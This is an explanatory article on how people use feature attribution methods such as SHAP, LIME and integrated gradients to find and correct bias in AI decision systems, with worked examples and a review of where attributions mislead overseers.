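# How people use feature attributions to find and correct bias in AI teammates

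## AI teammates, systematic bias and the human who oversees them

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that represent how much each input to an AI system raised or lowered one of its decisions. People who share a task with the system can use attributions to look for bias. If applicants' gender keeps lowering loan recommendations, for example, the attributions should show it. The person who makes the final decision can then reject those recommendations and ask the developers to change the system.

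### Teammates and tools

An AI teammate is a model or agent that recommends or makes decisions in a task it shares with people who can overrule it. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) defines human-agent teaming as at least one human and one AI agent working towards a common goal, where the agent may be anything from decision-support software to a physical robot.

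Some AI teammates only give advice. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) built a model that predicts whether a person asking for a small loan will repay it on time or late. The model uses the person's profile, which includes the loan amount, occupation, employment status and state of residence. A human partner sees the profile and the prediction, then answers on a five-point scale. The human's answer counts as the team's decision, and a neutral answer counts as agreement with the model.

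Other AI teammates take actions themselves. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) simulated a rescue robot that searches 14 offices for fire victims, a task modelled on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with a real robot. The human-robot team has to decide, for example, whether to put out a fire before evacuating a mildly injured victim, or whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured one. The robot estimates how morally sensitive each situation is, makes the less sensitive decisions itself and passes the rest to a human supervisor, who can also take over decisions the robot has kept.

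Verhagen distinguishes a teammate from a tool, such as a remote-controlled robot, by its autonomy and interdependence. A teammate can act on its own initiative, and its results and the human's depend on each other. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describe the same shift and adopt four commitments for teamwork from Klein and colleagues: the parties agree to work together, can predict each other's actions, can direct each other, and maintain common ground. By that standard, the loan model is a teammate only in a loose sense, because it issues one prediction per applicant and takes no account of the reply. But a person can overrule it, as they can the robot, and oversight depends on that ability.

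### Rules, errors and biases

Every AI teammate follows a decision rule that maps inputs to decisions. Developers can write the rule by hand, or an algorithm can learn it from data. The loan model is a logistic regression. Training gave each input a weight, the weighted inputs add up to a score, and the score determines whether the model predicts "complete" or "late". The rescue agent uses four linear regressions, one for each kind of decision, and the researchers fitted them to ratings from 54 people.

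No rule of this sort is always right; the loan models matched the original repayment records about 65% of the time. A wrong prediction is a random error if it was equally likely to affect any other applicant. Systematic bias is an error or unjustified preference that recurs whenever a certain feature or group is present. Over a thousand applicants, random errors spread across men and women alike, while systematic bias repeatedly affects the same group.

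A recurring preference need not be a bias, though. A lender that always favours people in steady employment has a good reason if they repay more often. A rescue agent that treats people unequally has grounds most of us would accept if it puts the critically injured first, but not if it puts men first. Whether a preference is a bias depends on a norm from outside the rule, such as a law, a professional standard or a view about fairness. In *Identification and Mitigation of Bias in Human-AI Teams* (2022), an expert committee of the US National Academies traced the most common form of AI bias to training data that deviate systematically from a norm, and judged that such biases may often be hidden from users.

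Goyal and colleagues deliberately introduced this kind of deviation into their data. The loan records did not include gender, because US law forbids lenders to consider it. The researchers assigned each past borrower a gender so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. The model learned to associate women with late repayment.

### Protected features, proxies and the four-fifths rule

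Gender is a protected feature, meaning that decisions should not, or legally may not, depend on it. A rule that uses a protected feature has a direct bias. Removing the feature may not remove the bias, because a rule can be biased indirectly through a proxy feature, which is a permitted input that correlates with the protected one. Goyal and colleagues' examples are zip code as a proxy for race, length of credit for age, and university for gender.

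In the experiment, some models received the applicant's university but not their gender, and several of the universities were women's colleges. Attendance at one of these colleges had a correlation with gender of at least 0.273 in absolute value (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation), while no other numerical input exceeded 0.014. A model could therefore still mark women down without being given anyone's gender.

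Direct or indirect, the bias shows up in outcomes. Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and one can express it as a ratio:

parity = acceptance rate for women ÷ acceptance rate for men

Each participant in the loan experiment judged ten applicants per round, five women and five men. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women (40%) and three of the men (60%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was about 0.67. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio above 1 favours women. The model fails the four-fifths rule in US anti-discrimination law, under which a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

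The ratio is a crude measure of how well a person oversees an AI. If two of five women and three of five men are accepted, the ratio is 0.67, and either accepting one more woman or turning down one of the men raises it to 1. The ratio doesn't reflect whether that woman would have repaid or that man would have defaulted, so a person can restore parity and still get individual cases wrong. Other fairness measures exist, but a set of decisions generally can't satisfy all of them at once. Goyal and colleagues chose parity partly because earlier studies had found that lay people understand it better than the alternatives.

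### From an attribution to a corrected rule

Parity is measured over a batch of decisions, but an overseer usually sees them one at a time. Feature attributions help explain a single decision by dividing the difference between it and a baseline, usually the average prediction, among the input features. SHAP is a well-known family of methods for doing this. Participants in the loan experiment saw a simpler version, with a bar beside each feature, coloured blue if the feature pushed the prediction towards "complete" and red if it pushed towards "late". This display is a local explanation because it concerns a single decision, whereas a global explanation summarises the AI's rule over many decisions.

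Verhagen counts the identification of biases that need adjustment among the uses of feature attributions. For an attribution to serve that purpose, several things have to happen in order:

1. The attribution reflects the rule. If gender moved the decision, the number beside gender has to show it.
2. A person sees a pattern. One red bar beside "female" may mean little, and somebody has to notice that it returns in one woman's profile after another.
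3. That person judges the pattern to be wrong. A red bar beside the name of a college looks harmless to anyone who does not think about who studies there.
4. The person overrides the decisions that the bias has spoiled and leaves the sound ones alone.
5. Someone changes the rule, so that the error does not return with the next applicant.

A failure at any step can make the whole process fail. An overseer who treats every case in isolation gains little from a faithful attribution, and even an alert overseer will focus on the wrong feature if the attribution is misleading. A person may also recognise the bias and still approve the decisions, or reject so many that new errors replace the old ones. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about a third of the time.

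Overriding an AI's decision changes the outcome of one case but leaves the AI's rule as it was. If a loan officer accepts a woman whom a biased model marked down, the model will still mark down the next woman. Correcting the rule, by editing, constraining or retraining it, affects all later cases. Often different people override decisions and correct rules. The loan officer cannot retrain the model, and the developer, who can, never meets the applicants. Unless someone tells the developer about the error, the officer has to keep catching it for as long as the system is in use.

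The usual standard for overrides is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Rejecting every recommendation fails this standard, as does accepting every one. Verhagen similarly describes trust as appropriate when it matches the agent's actual trustworthiness. But trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person may distrust a system and still follow it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. It is especially problematic when the system is itself biased, because the overseer then needs to rely on it more for some groups than for others. For example, a "late" prediction from the loan model deserves less credence when the applicant is a woman.

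### The National Academies review

The same 2022 review of human-AI teaming, written largely with military operations in mind, includes a chapter on what people need to know about an AI teammate. The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* adopts a definition of transparency as the "understandability and predictability of the system" and divides it into two components. Display transparency gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Explainability, which includes feature attributions, gives backward-looking information about the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. The committee expected explanations to do little for decisions under time pressure, when people cannot absorb them, and to help mainly by improving people's mental model for the next occasion. With enough time for review, explanations could affect the decision itself. A loan officer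 normally has that time, but the supervisor of a robot in a burning building may not.

Much of the evidence on display transparency was favourable. In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, adding an agent's reasoning to the display raised correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Also showing the agent's uncertainty raised correct rejection by another 14%, but correct use by only 2%. People therefore relied on the agent more appropriately, and the larger gains were in correct rejection, which matters most for catching bias. The committee was warier about explanations, which can increase trust and risk over-reliance even when they give the recipient no meaningful new information.

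The National Academies committee rejected the common assumption that a human overseer provides an independent check on an AI system. People often anchor on the system's recommendation first and then gather information for or against it. Suppose a model errs in one case in five, and an independent checker misses one in five of those errors. Then one case in 25 contains an uncaught error. If the model's recommendation sways the checker, the checker will miss more errors.

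The committee cited air traffic controllers who performed better alone than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft. It also reported that people are much more likely to err with wrong advice than with no advice, and put the increase at 30–60%. That range comes from three studies dating from 1994 to 2001, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect with present systems. The form of the advice also mattered. Helicopter pilots tended to follow a single computed flight path even when better ones existed, but were more likely to choose the best route when shown several options. The committee added that most efforts to make machine-learning outputs interpretable had served experts and developers, and that much less work had focused on the people who use the systems.

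### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers nevertheless rely on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*). As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly with the tools available. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. A person can know about this bias and still have it, so requiring awareness is a modest demand. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's reference to automation bias.

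Several high-risk systems are similar to the examples above. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages, and systems that set priorities for emergency responders or dispatch them.

Article 14 lets the overseer override the system's output but not correct the rule behind it. Correcting the rule is chiefly the responsibility of providers, who have a separate obligation to detect, prevent and correct biases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also allows organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers) to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Without data on ethnic origin, for instance, an organisation cannot calculate a parity ratio between ethnic groups.

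As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already in use by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

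## How a decision is divided among its input features

An attribution method takes one output of a decision rule and splits it among the inputs. Take an invented rescue agent that scores every victim it finds and goes to the one with the highest score first:

score = 1.0 × severity − 0.5 × distance − 2.0 × (over 70)

The last input is 1 for a victim over 70 and 0 for anyone else. Across all the victims the agent deals with, severity averages 5, distance averages 4, and 30% are over 70. The average score is therefore 5 − 2 − 0.6 = 2.4, which is the baseline.

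Victim A has a severity of 8, lies at a distance of 4 and is over 70. A's score is 8 − 2 − 2 = 4.0, which is 1.6 above the baseline. An attribution splits that 1.6 among the three inputs. Anyone who can see the weights could do this on paper. A general method must also work for neural networks, which have no such weights to read off, and for the many learned rules in which the effect of one input depends on the values of the others.

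### The Shapley value

The usual solution comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players in 1953. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 seats. Two large parties hold 49 seats each, a small party holds 2, and passing a vote takes a simple majority. No party can win alone, but any two can win together. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join gets the credit because it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as the others.

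In the version for AI, as the textbook chapter *Shapley Values* explains, the game is the prediction for a single case. The players are the inputs, and the attribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

- C is a set of inputs that leaves out i. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(C) is the output one would expect from knowing only the inputs in C and averaging over the rest.
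- The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected output when input i becomes known as well.
- The first bracket is a weight. Here n is the number of inputs, |C| is the number in C, and the exclamation mark stands for a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The weight equals the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

The LMU Munich lecture slides Interpretable Machine Learning apply the formula to a model that predicts bike rentals from humidity, temperature and wind speed. For one observation the model predicts 2,573 rentals, against an average of 4,515. The calculation for humidity has four rows:

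| Inputs already known | Prediction without humidity | Prediction with humidity | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,515 | 4,635 | +120 | 2/6 |
| Temperature | 3,087 | 3,060 | −27 | 1/6 |
| Wind speed | 4,359 | 4,450 | +91 | 1/6 |
| Temperature and wind speed | 2,623 | 2,573 | −50 | 2/6 |

The weighted sum is +34, so the chart would show humidity pushing the prediction up slightly. But in the last row, where the other two inputs are already known, humidity lowers the prediction by 50. Someone who tested the model by hiding only humidity would therefore conclude that it pushes the prediction down. Both conclusions are correct, because the effect of humidity depends on which other inputs are known, and the Shapley value is an average over those possibilities.

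Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this idea together with several existing explanation methods under the name SHAP. They considered all methods that explain an output as a sum of effects, one per input, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once. "Missingness" means that an absent input gets an attribution of zero. "Consistency" means that if the rule changes so that an input contributes more, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall. The third property, "local accuracy", matters most to an overseer:

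output = baseline + sum of all attributions

Local accuracy means that the attributions account for the entire score. If gender affected a decision, the effect has to appear somewhere in the chart, although it may appear beside the wrong input when inputs are correlated.

Calculating the attributions exactly can take a lot of computation, because each extra input doubles the number of sets. Three inputs give 8 sets, and twenty give more than a million. In practice, software approximates the attributions. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, evaluates a sample of the sets and estimates the attributions by weighted regression. Deep SHAP uses the layered structure of a neural network to work faster.

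### The linear case

For a linear rule with independent inputs, the formula becomes very simple. Each unknown input stands at its average. When input i becomes known, its term in the rule changes from weight × average to weight × value, and the size of that change is the same whichever other inputs are known. Every row of the table would show the same change. The row weights add up to 1, so

φᵢ = weight × (value − average)

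Lundberg and Lee give this result as Linear SHAP. Their paper prints the baseline as the rule's constant term, but the attributions add up to the output only if the baseline is the average output. For victim A the calculation is:

- severity: 1.0 × (8 − 5) = +3.0
- distance: −0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0
- over 70: −2.0 × (1 − 0.3) = −1.4

The baseline of 2.4 plus these three numbers gives 4.0, as it should. Victim B has a severity of 7, is also at a distance of 4, and is under 70. B's attributions are +2.0 for severity, 0 for distance and −2.0 × (0 − 0.3) = +0.6 for age. Added to the baseline, they give B a score of 5.0.

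The same arithmetic works for the linear regressions in the Rotterdam-style rescue robot. It also works for the loan model if it is applied to the model's summed score rather than the probability calculated from that score.

### Reading the bars

The agent rescues B first, although A is worse hurt. A human teammate would typically see the attributions as bars, which extend to the right if an input raised the score and to the left if it lowered it:

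```
Victim A   baseline 2.4   score 4.0
severity 8            |███████████████ +3.0
distance 4            | 0
over 70: yes   ███████| −1.4

Victim B   baseline 2.4   score 5.0
severity 7            |██████████ +2.0
distance 4            | 0
over 70: no           |███ +0.6
```

The teammate can compare the charts row by row. Severity favours A by 1.0, distance favours neither, and age favours B by 2.0, which leaves B ahead by 1.0. Age decided the order, because without the age term A would score 6.0 and B 5.0, and the agent would go to A first. The comparison also shows that, at equal distance, a victim over 70 has to be two severity points worse off than a younger one to get the same score.

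A teammate who saw only the chart for the chosen victim would probably miss this. B's chart has a long bar for severity and a short one for age, and neither looks like a penalty. The −1.4 appears in the chart of the victim the agent left for later.

Even with both charts, the teammate learns only that the agent uses age and how much difference it makes. The weight of −2.0 might reflect sound evidence that older victims are less likely to survive a rescue, or the prejudice of the people who rated the training cases. The bar would be −1.4 either way, because the calculation uses only the rule and the averages. It treats severity and age identically, without distinguishing legitimate inputs from protected ones.

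The length of a bar also depends on the other victims in the building. In a nursing home where 90% of the victims are over 70, the same rule would give A an age attribution of −2.0 × (1 − 0.9) = −0.2 and B one of +1.8. The rule still subtracts two points for every older victim, but most charts would show almost no bar for age, and a few would show a large bonus for being under 70. A developer can avoid this by measuring from a fixed reference victim instead of the average. If the reference victim is under 70, A's age bar is −2.0 and B's is 0. The gap between the two victims' age bars is 2.0 with any of these baselines, so comparing two cases is safer than relying on a single bar.

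Researchers have proposed many ways to fill in the unknown inputs, and each gives a different version of the Shapley value. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants reviewed cases from five risk datasets, including credit applications and real financial transactions, and classified each as a risk or not. They saw the model's score either with a bar chart and short verbal reasons or with no explanation. Over 3,735 reviews, none of the eight versions made decisions more accurate than no explanation did, but explanations consistently made people more confident. The participants were not looking for bias, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether bar charts help people find it, but it is evidence against assuming that a correct chart will improve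 a decision by itself.

### LIME and gradients

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a single decision without access to the inside of the model. It creates thousands of altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original and limiting how many words or patches the linear model may use. The user has to choose how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less like the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. This approach relies on the original model being roughly linear near the case being explained, which may be true even if the model is very irregular overall. Where it is not, LIME may be unable to give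 a faithful explanation. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a 1,000-tree model took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values and can break local accuracy or consistency. Their Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression with settings that do produce Shapley values.

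Gradient methods use the model's internals and suit images and text, where the inputs can number in the thousands. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input changed very slightly, much like a weight in a linear rule. The simplest method multiplies each input by its gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) pointed out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that this fails wherever the output has levelled off. Suppose an output rises in step with its input from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it raised the output from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is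 2, which gives the correct attribution of 1. For images the baseline is usually a black picture, and for text it is zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline, and 20 to 300 steps along the line usually bring the sum within 5% of it.

Both methods have exposed models that relied on the wrong inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a model for classifying questions treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. Such errors are easy to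 recognise once exposed, because the inputs clearly have nothing to do with the task. It is harder to judge whether a rescue score is wrong to use age, since there could be a reason for it.

Two sound methods can also disagree about the same decision. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a rule whose output is the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients follow a straight line between those two points and give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the line. The Shapley value gives each input half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". The straight line is also a choice, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces it with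 a different path. The bars may therefore change when a vendor changes the attribution method, even if the rule stays the same.

### Agents that act over time

A robot makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next, whereas a loan model makes one prediction per applicant. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from rewards what to do in each situation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining these agents. To apply SHAP or LIME, researchers treat the agent's state (what it observes at a given moment) as the input and its action as the output. The agent's policy is the decision rule that connects the two.

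An action such as "turn right" has to be represented by a number before it can be divided among the input features. Beechey and colleagues use the probability that the agent will take the action. The baseline is the average probability of that action over the states the agent visits, and the attributions add up to the difference between these two probabilities.

One example is a self-driving car that reads a road sign at each junction. At the first junction, the sign shows an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the car is certain to turn right. With the whole sign hidden, it would turn right half the time, so the sign raises the probability of a right turn by 0.5. If the car would choose at random whenever the arrow was hidden, the arrow gets +0.5 and the distance gets 0. If the car would also turn right on seeing "10 miles" alone, each gets +0.25. Both versions of the car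 behave identically when the whole sign is visible. Their attributions differ because they would behave differently with part of the sign hidden, and for a real agent the explainer usually has to assume what that behavior would be.

Beechey and colleagues also divide the outcome, measured as the agent's expected total reward. In the example, the car loses 1 point for every move and gains 10 for arriving. At the first junction, the left and right routes to the destination are equally long, so the outcome attributions of arrow and distance are both 0, even though the sign determined the turn. At the second junction, where a wrong turn takes the car off the map, the expected reward is 9 with the sign and 4 without it. If the car follows only the arrow, all 5 points are attributed to the arrow. The distinction between action and outcome attributions matters for oversight. Suppose a rescue robot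 always goes to men first but still reaches everyone in time, and its reward depends only on how many people it saves. The outcome attribution of gender would be 0, but action attributions would reveal the preference.

To see how an agent behaves during a task, researchers calculate attributions at every state of an episode, which is one run from start to finish, and plot a curve for each input. Saulières reproduces such a plot from Wang and colleagues' work on crane control, in which each input's importance changes during the task. For the invented rescue agent, victim A's distance attribution would climb from 0 to +2.0 as the robot approached, while the age attribution stayed at −1.4 throughout. A teammate might notice a flat line below zero more easily than a single short bar. Researchers can also average the values over many states for a global summary.

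Saulières counts 54 works that explain an agent's individual actions by how important each input was. Of these, 32 use heatmaps over images, 13 use SHAP and 3 use LIME. One way to make a heatmap is to blur or mask part of the image and measure how much the agent's choice changes. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a map for the action "move right" highlighted the player's character and the pills on the path to the right. The SHAP studies mostly concern engineering problems, such as traffic signals, power grid emergencies and a robot arm that moves a lever. They show that it is possible to calculate attributions for a working agent, but they offer little evidence on bias against people.

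Speed is also a problem for anyone supervising a robot in action. One study in the survey found LIME too slow for real-time use. The problem is worse when the agent is still learning, because every change to its policy makes earlier attributions out of date. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a second neural network to predict Shapley values directly from the state and the action. Once trained, this network covers every state the agent visits, and further training can update it as the policy changes. They prove that the best possible network of this kind would give exact values, but in practice a trained network only approximates them.

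The bars on the screen then come from another learned model, which makes its own errors. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used the same shortcut for their risk models and checked it against a slower, more thorough calculation. For the version of the Shapley value that sets unknown inputs to zero, both methods ranked the same input as most influential about 90% of the time.

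## Where attributions miss or misplace a bias

Even an exact attribution can assign a bias to the wrong feature or fail to show it. Whether it does depends largely on how the method fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. This choice matters little when inputs are independent, as in the worked examples so far, but the inputs to real decisions are usually correlated.

### Correlated features

Conditional Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs from past cases that match the known ones. For an applicant from a women's college, they would take gender from past applicants who went to such colleges, nearly all of them women. Interventional (or marginal) Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs from all past cases, so they would often combine the women's college with a man. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two agree only when the inputs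 are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a very small rule. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are either both 0 or both 1, equally often. The output is simply x₁, so the rule ignores x₂. The average output is 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and the method has 0.5 to divide. The credit for x₂ depends on which input becomes known first:

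| Order | Conditional credit for x₂ | Interventional credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ before x₁ | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| x₁ before x₂ | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 |

With conditional values, learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because x₁ must then also be 1. On average, x₂ gets half the credit for this increase, even though the rule never uses it. Interventional values assign the whole increase of 0.5 to x₁.

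Now let x₁ be attending a women's college and x₂ be being a woman. The conditional chart has a bar beside gender, which correctly shows that the rule affects women. But the chart would look the same if the rule used gender and ignored the college, so it can't help a developer decide which input to remove. The interventional chart has a bar only beside the college, the input the rule uses. But an overseer who checks only the gender row will find nothing, and people often fail to recognise a college as a proxy for gender.

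Researchers disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional values. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call this the "indirect influence" debate. Some researchers want an attribution to credit inputs that affect the output only through other inputs, while others find it paradoxical to credit an input that the rule ignores. Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional values because they think an explanation should describe what happens to the output when someone sets an input by hand. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and used interventional ones as an approximation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the application. For oversight, this suggests using interventional values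 to find the part of the rule to change, and conditional values to find out whether a group is affected at all.

Kumar and colleagues explain that conditional values require an additional model of how the inputs are related, while interventional values depend on the rule's output for unrealistic cases, such as a man at a women's college, that are rare or absent in the training data. Conditional values are also harder to approximate. The fast approximation that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used was about 90% reliable in picking the top input when unknown inputs were set to zero, but only 63% reliable for conditional values.

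A value of zero for the protected feature does not show that a rule is unbiased, whether the values are conditional or interventional. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an example in which x₁ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected feature is the square of x₁. One group therefore has x₁ values of −1 and 1, and the other has −2 and 2. If the score is x₁, both groups average 0, so knowing someone's group does not change their expected score, and the protected feature gets an attribution of 0. But a lender that accepts everyone who scores above 1.5 accepts half of the second group and nobody from the first. Conditional values would reveal this difference if they were computed for the lender's decision instead of the score. The protected feature's interventional value would still be 0, because the rule doesn't use that feature.

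*Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) compares SHAP with a causal analysis of real US mortgage data. In a model trained to predict denials, SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points to race. The causal analysis put the direct effect of race at 1.9 points or more, and found another 6.1 points that ran through factors such as credit score and debt-to-income ratio. A SHAP chart shows that indirect effect under those factors, mixed with legitimate information about risk. SHAP explains the trained model, while the causal analysis estimates an effect in the mortgage decisions, so the gap between 0.8 and 1.9 is not purely an error in SHAP. Still, it would be a mistake to read the SHAP attribution to race as a measure of discrimination.

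Correlation also makes attributions unstable when developers retrain a model. If gender and college carry nearly the same information, the model may rely mostly on gender after one training run and mostly on college after the next, with equal accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete. Conditional values do not solve the problem when the two features have the same true effect. So if the gender bar shrinks after retraining, the attribution may have moved to the college row. Even without retraining, SHAP values depend on the sample of past cases that the software uses to fill in unknown inputs, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains.

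### Penalties for combinations

Some biases affect only people who have two features together. Suppose a rescue agent subtracts 2.0 points from the score of any woman over 70 and nothing from anyone else. Half the victims are women, half are over 70, and the two features are independent. A quarter of the victims get the penalty, so the baseline is −0.5. The Shapley formula gives these attributions:

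| Victim | Effect of the rule | Age bar | Gender bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman over 70 | −2.0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Man over 70 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Woman under 70 | 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Man under 70 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The older woman's chart has two equal, moderate bars, which don't show that the penalty depends on the combination. A rule that subtracted 1.5 points for being a woman and another 1.5 for being over 70 would give her the same bars, but it would also penalise older men and younger women.

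The man over 70 has a negative bar for age, although the penalty does not apply to him and his score would be the same if he were younger. The bar is negative because learning his age makes the penalty more likely while his gender is still unknown. An overseer who saw many such charts could conclude that the agent is biased against older people in general.

### The impossibility theorem

People often read a bar as a prediction of what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, proved that this reading can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

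- Complete: the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline (local accuracy).
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose a user looks at an attribution and has to judge whether the output would respond to a small change in the feature. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when the output does respond, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when it does not. Both refer to the model on which the user does worst. Someone who ignores the chart and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each. The theorem states that for any way of reading the chart,

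sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

so no reading can guarantee better results than the coin.

The reason is that the attribution also depends on how the model behaves far from the applicant's case. Suppose a model's only input is age, and the applicant is 40. The attribution must equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If the model gives everybody 0.5, the attribution is 0. Another model might give 0.5 at age 40, rise steeply on either side of it, and have high and low scores elsewhere that average out at 0.5. Its attribution is also 0, even though changing the applicant's age by one year would change the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist for any two kinds of behaviour that a user might want to tell apart.

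The theorem requires that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes cases outside that range. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bent lines further away, as neural networks of moderate size can. Linear models are not rich enough, and attributions describe them correctly, so the theorem does not apply to the rescue robot's linear regressions or the loan model's summed score. The proof assumes continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. It does not directly cover a yes-or-no input such as "female", although the example of the man over 70 shows that misleading bars also occur with such inputs.

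Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the worst case is typical, using five tabular datasets, including credit approvals, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and varied individual features of 20 test cases by up to 10% of the feature's range. They checked whether the attributions had correctly predicted the direction of the effect, or which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because both concentrate on the model's behaviour near the case being explained. No method clearly beat chance on the image data.

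### Unknown shortcuts

An overseer who suspects a gender bias knows which row of the chart to check, but developers often don't suspect any particular bias. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that situation with image classifiers that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. In the normal models used for comparison, adding the signal moved fewer than 10%.

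The researchers then compared heatmaps from four gradient-based methods, using a similarity index on which two random images score close to 0. When the tag was in the X-ray, heatmaps of the bone-age model that relied on it scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map highlighting only the tag. But heatmaps of normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so the methods tended to raise false alarms. The methods also had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. No heatmap could highlight the tag in an image that didn't contain it, so a user who happened to inspect ordinary images would learn nothing about the shortcut.

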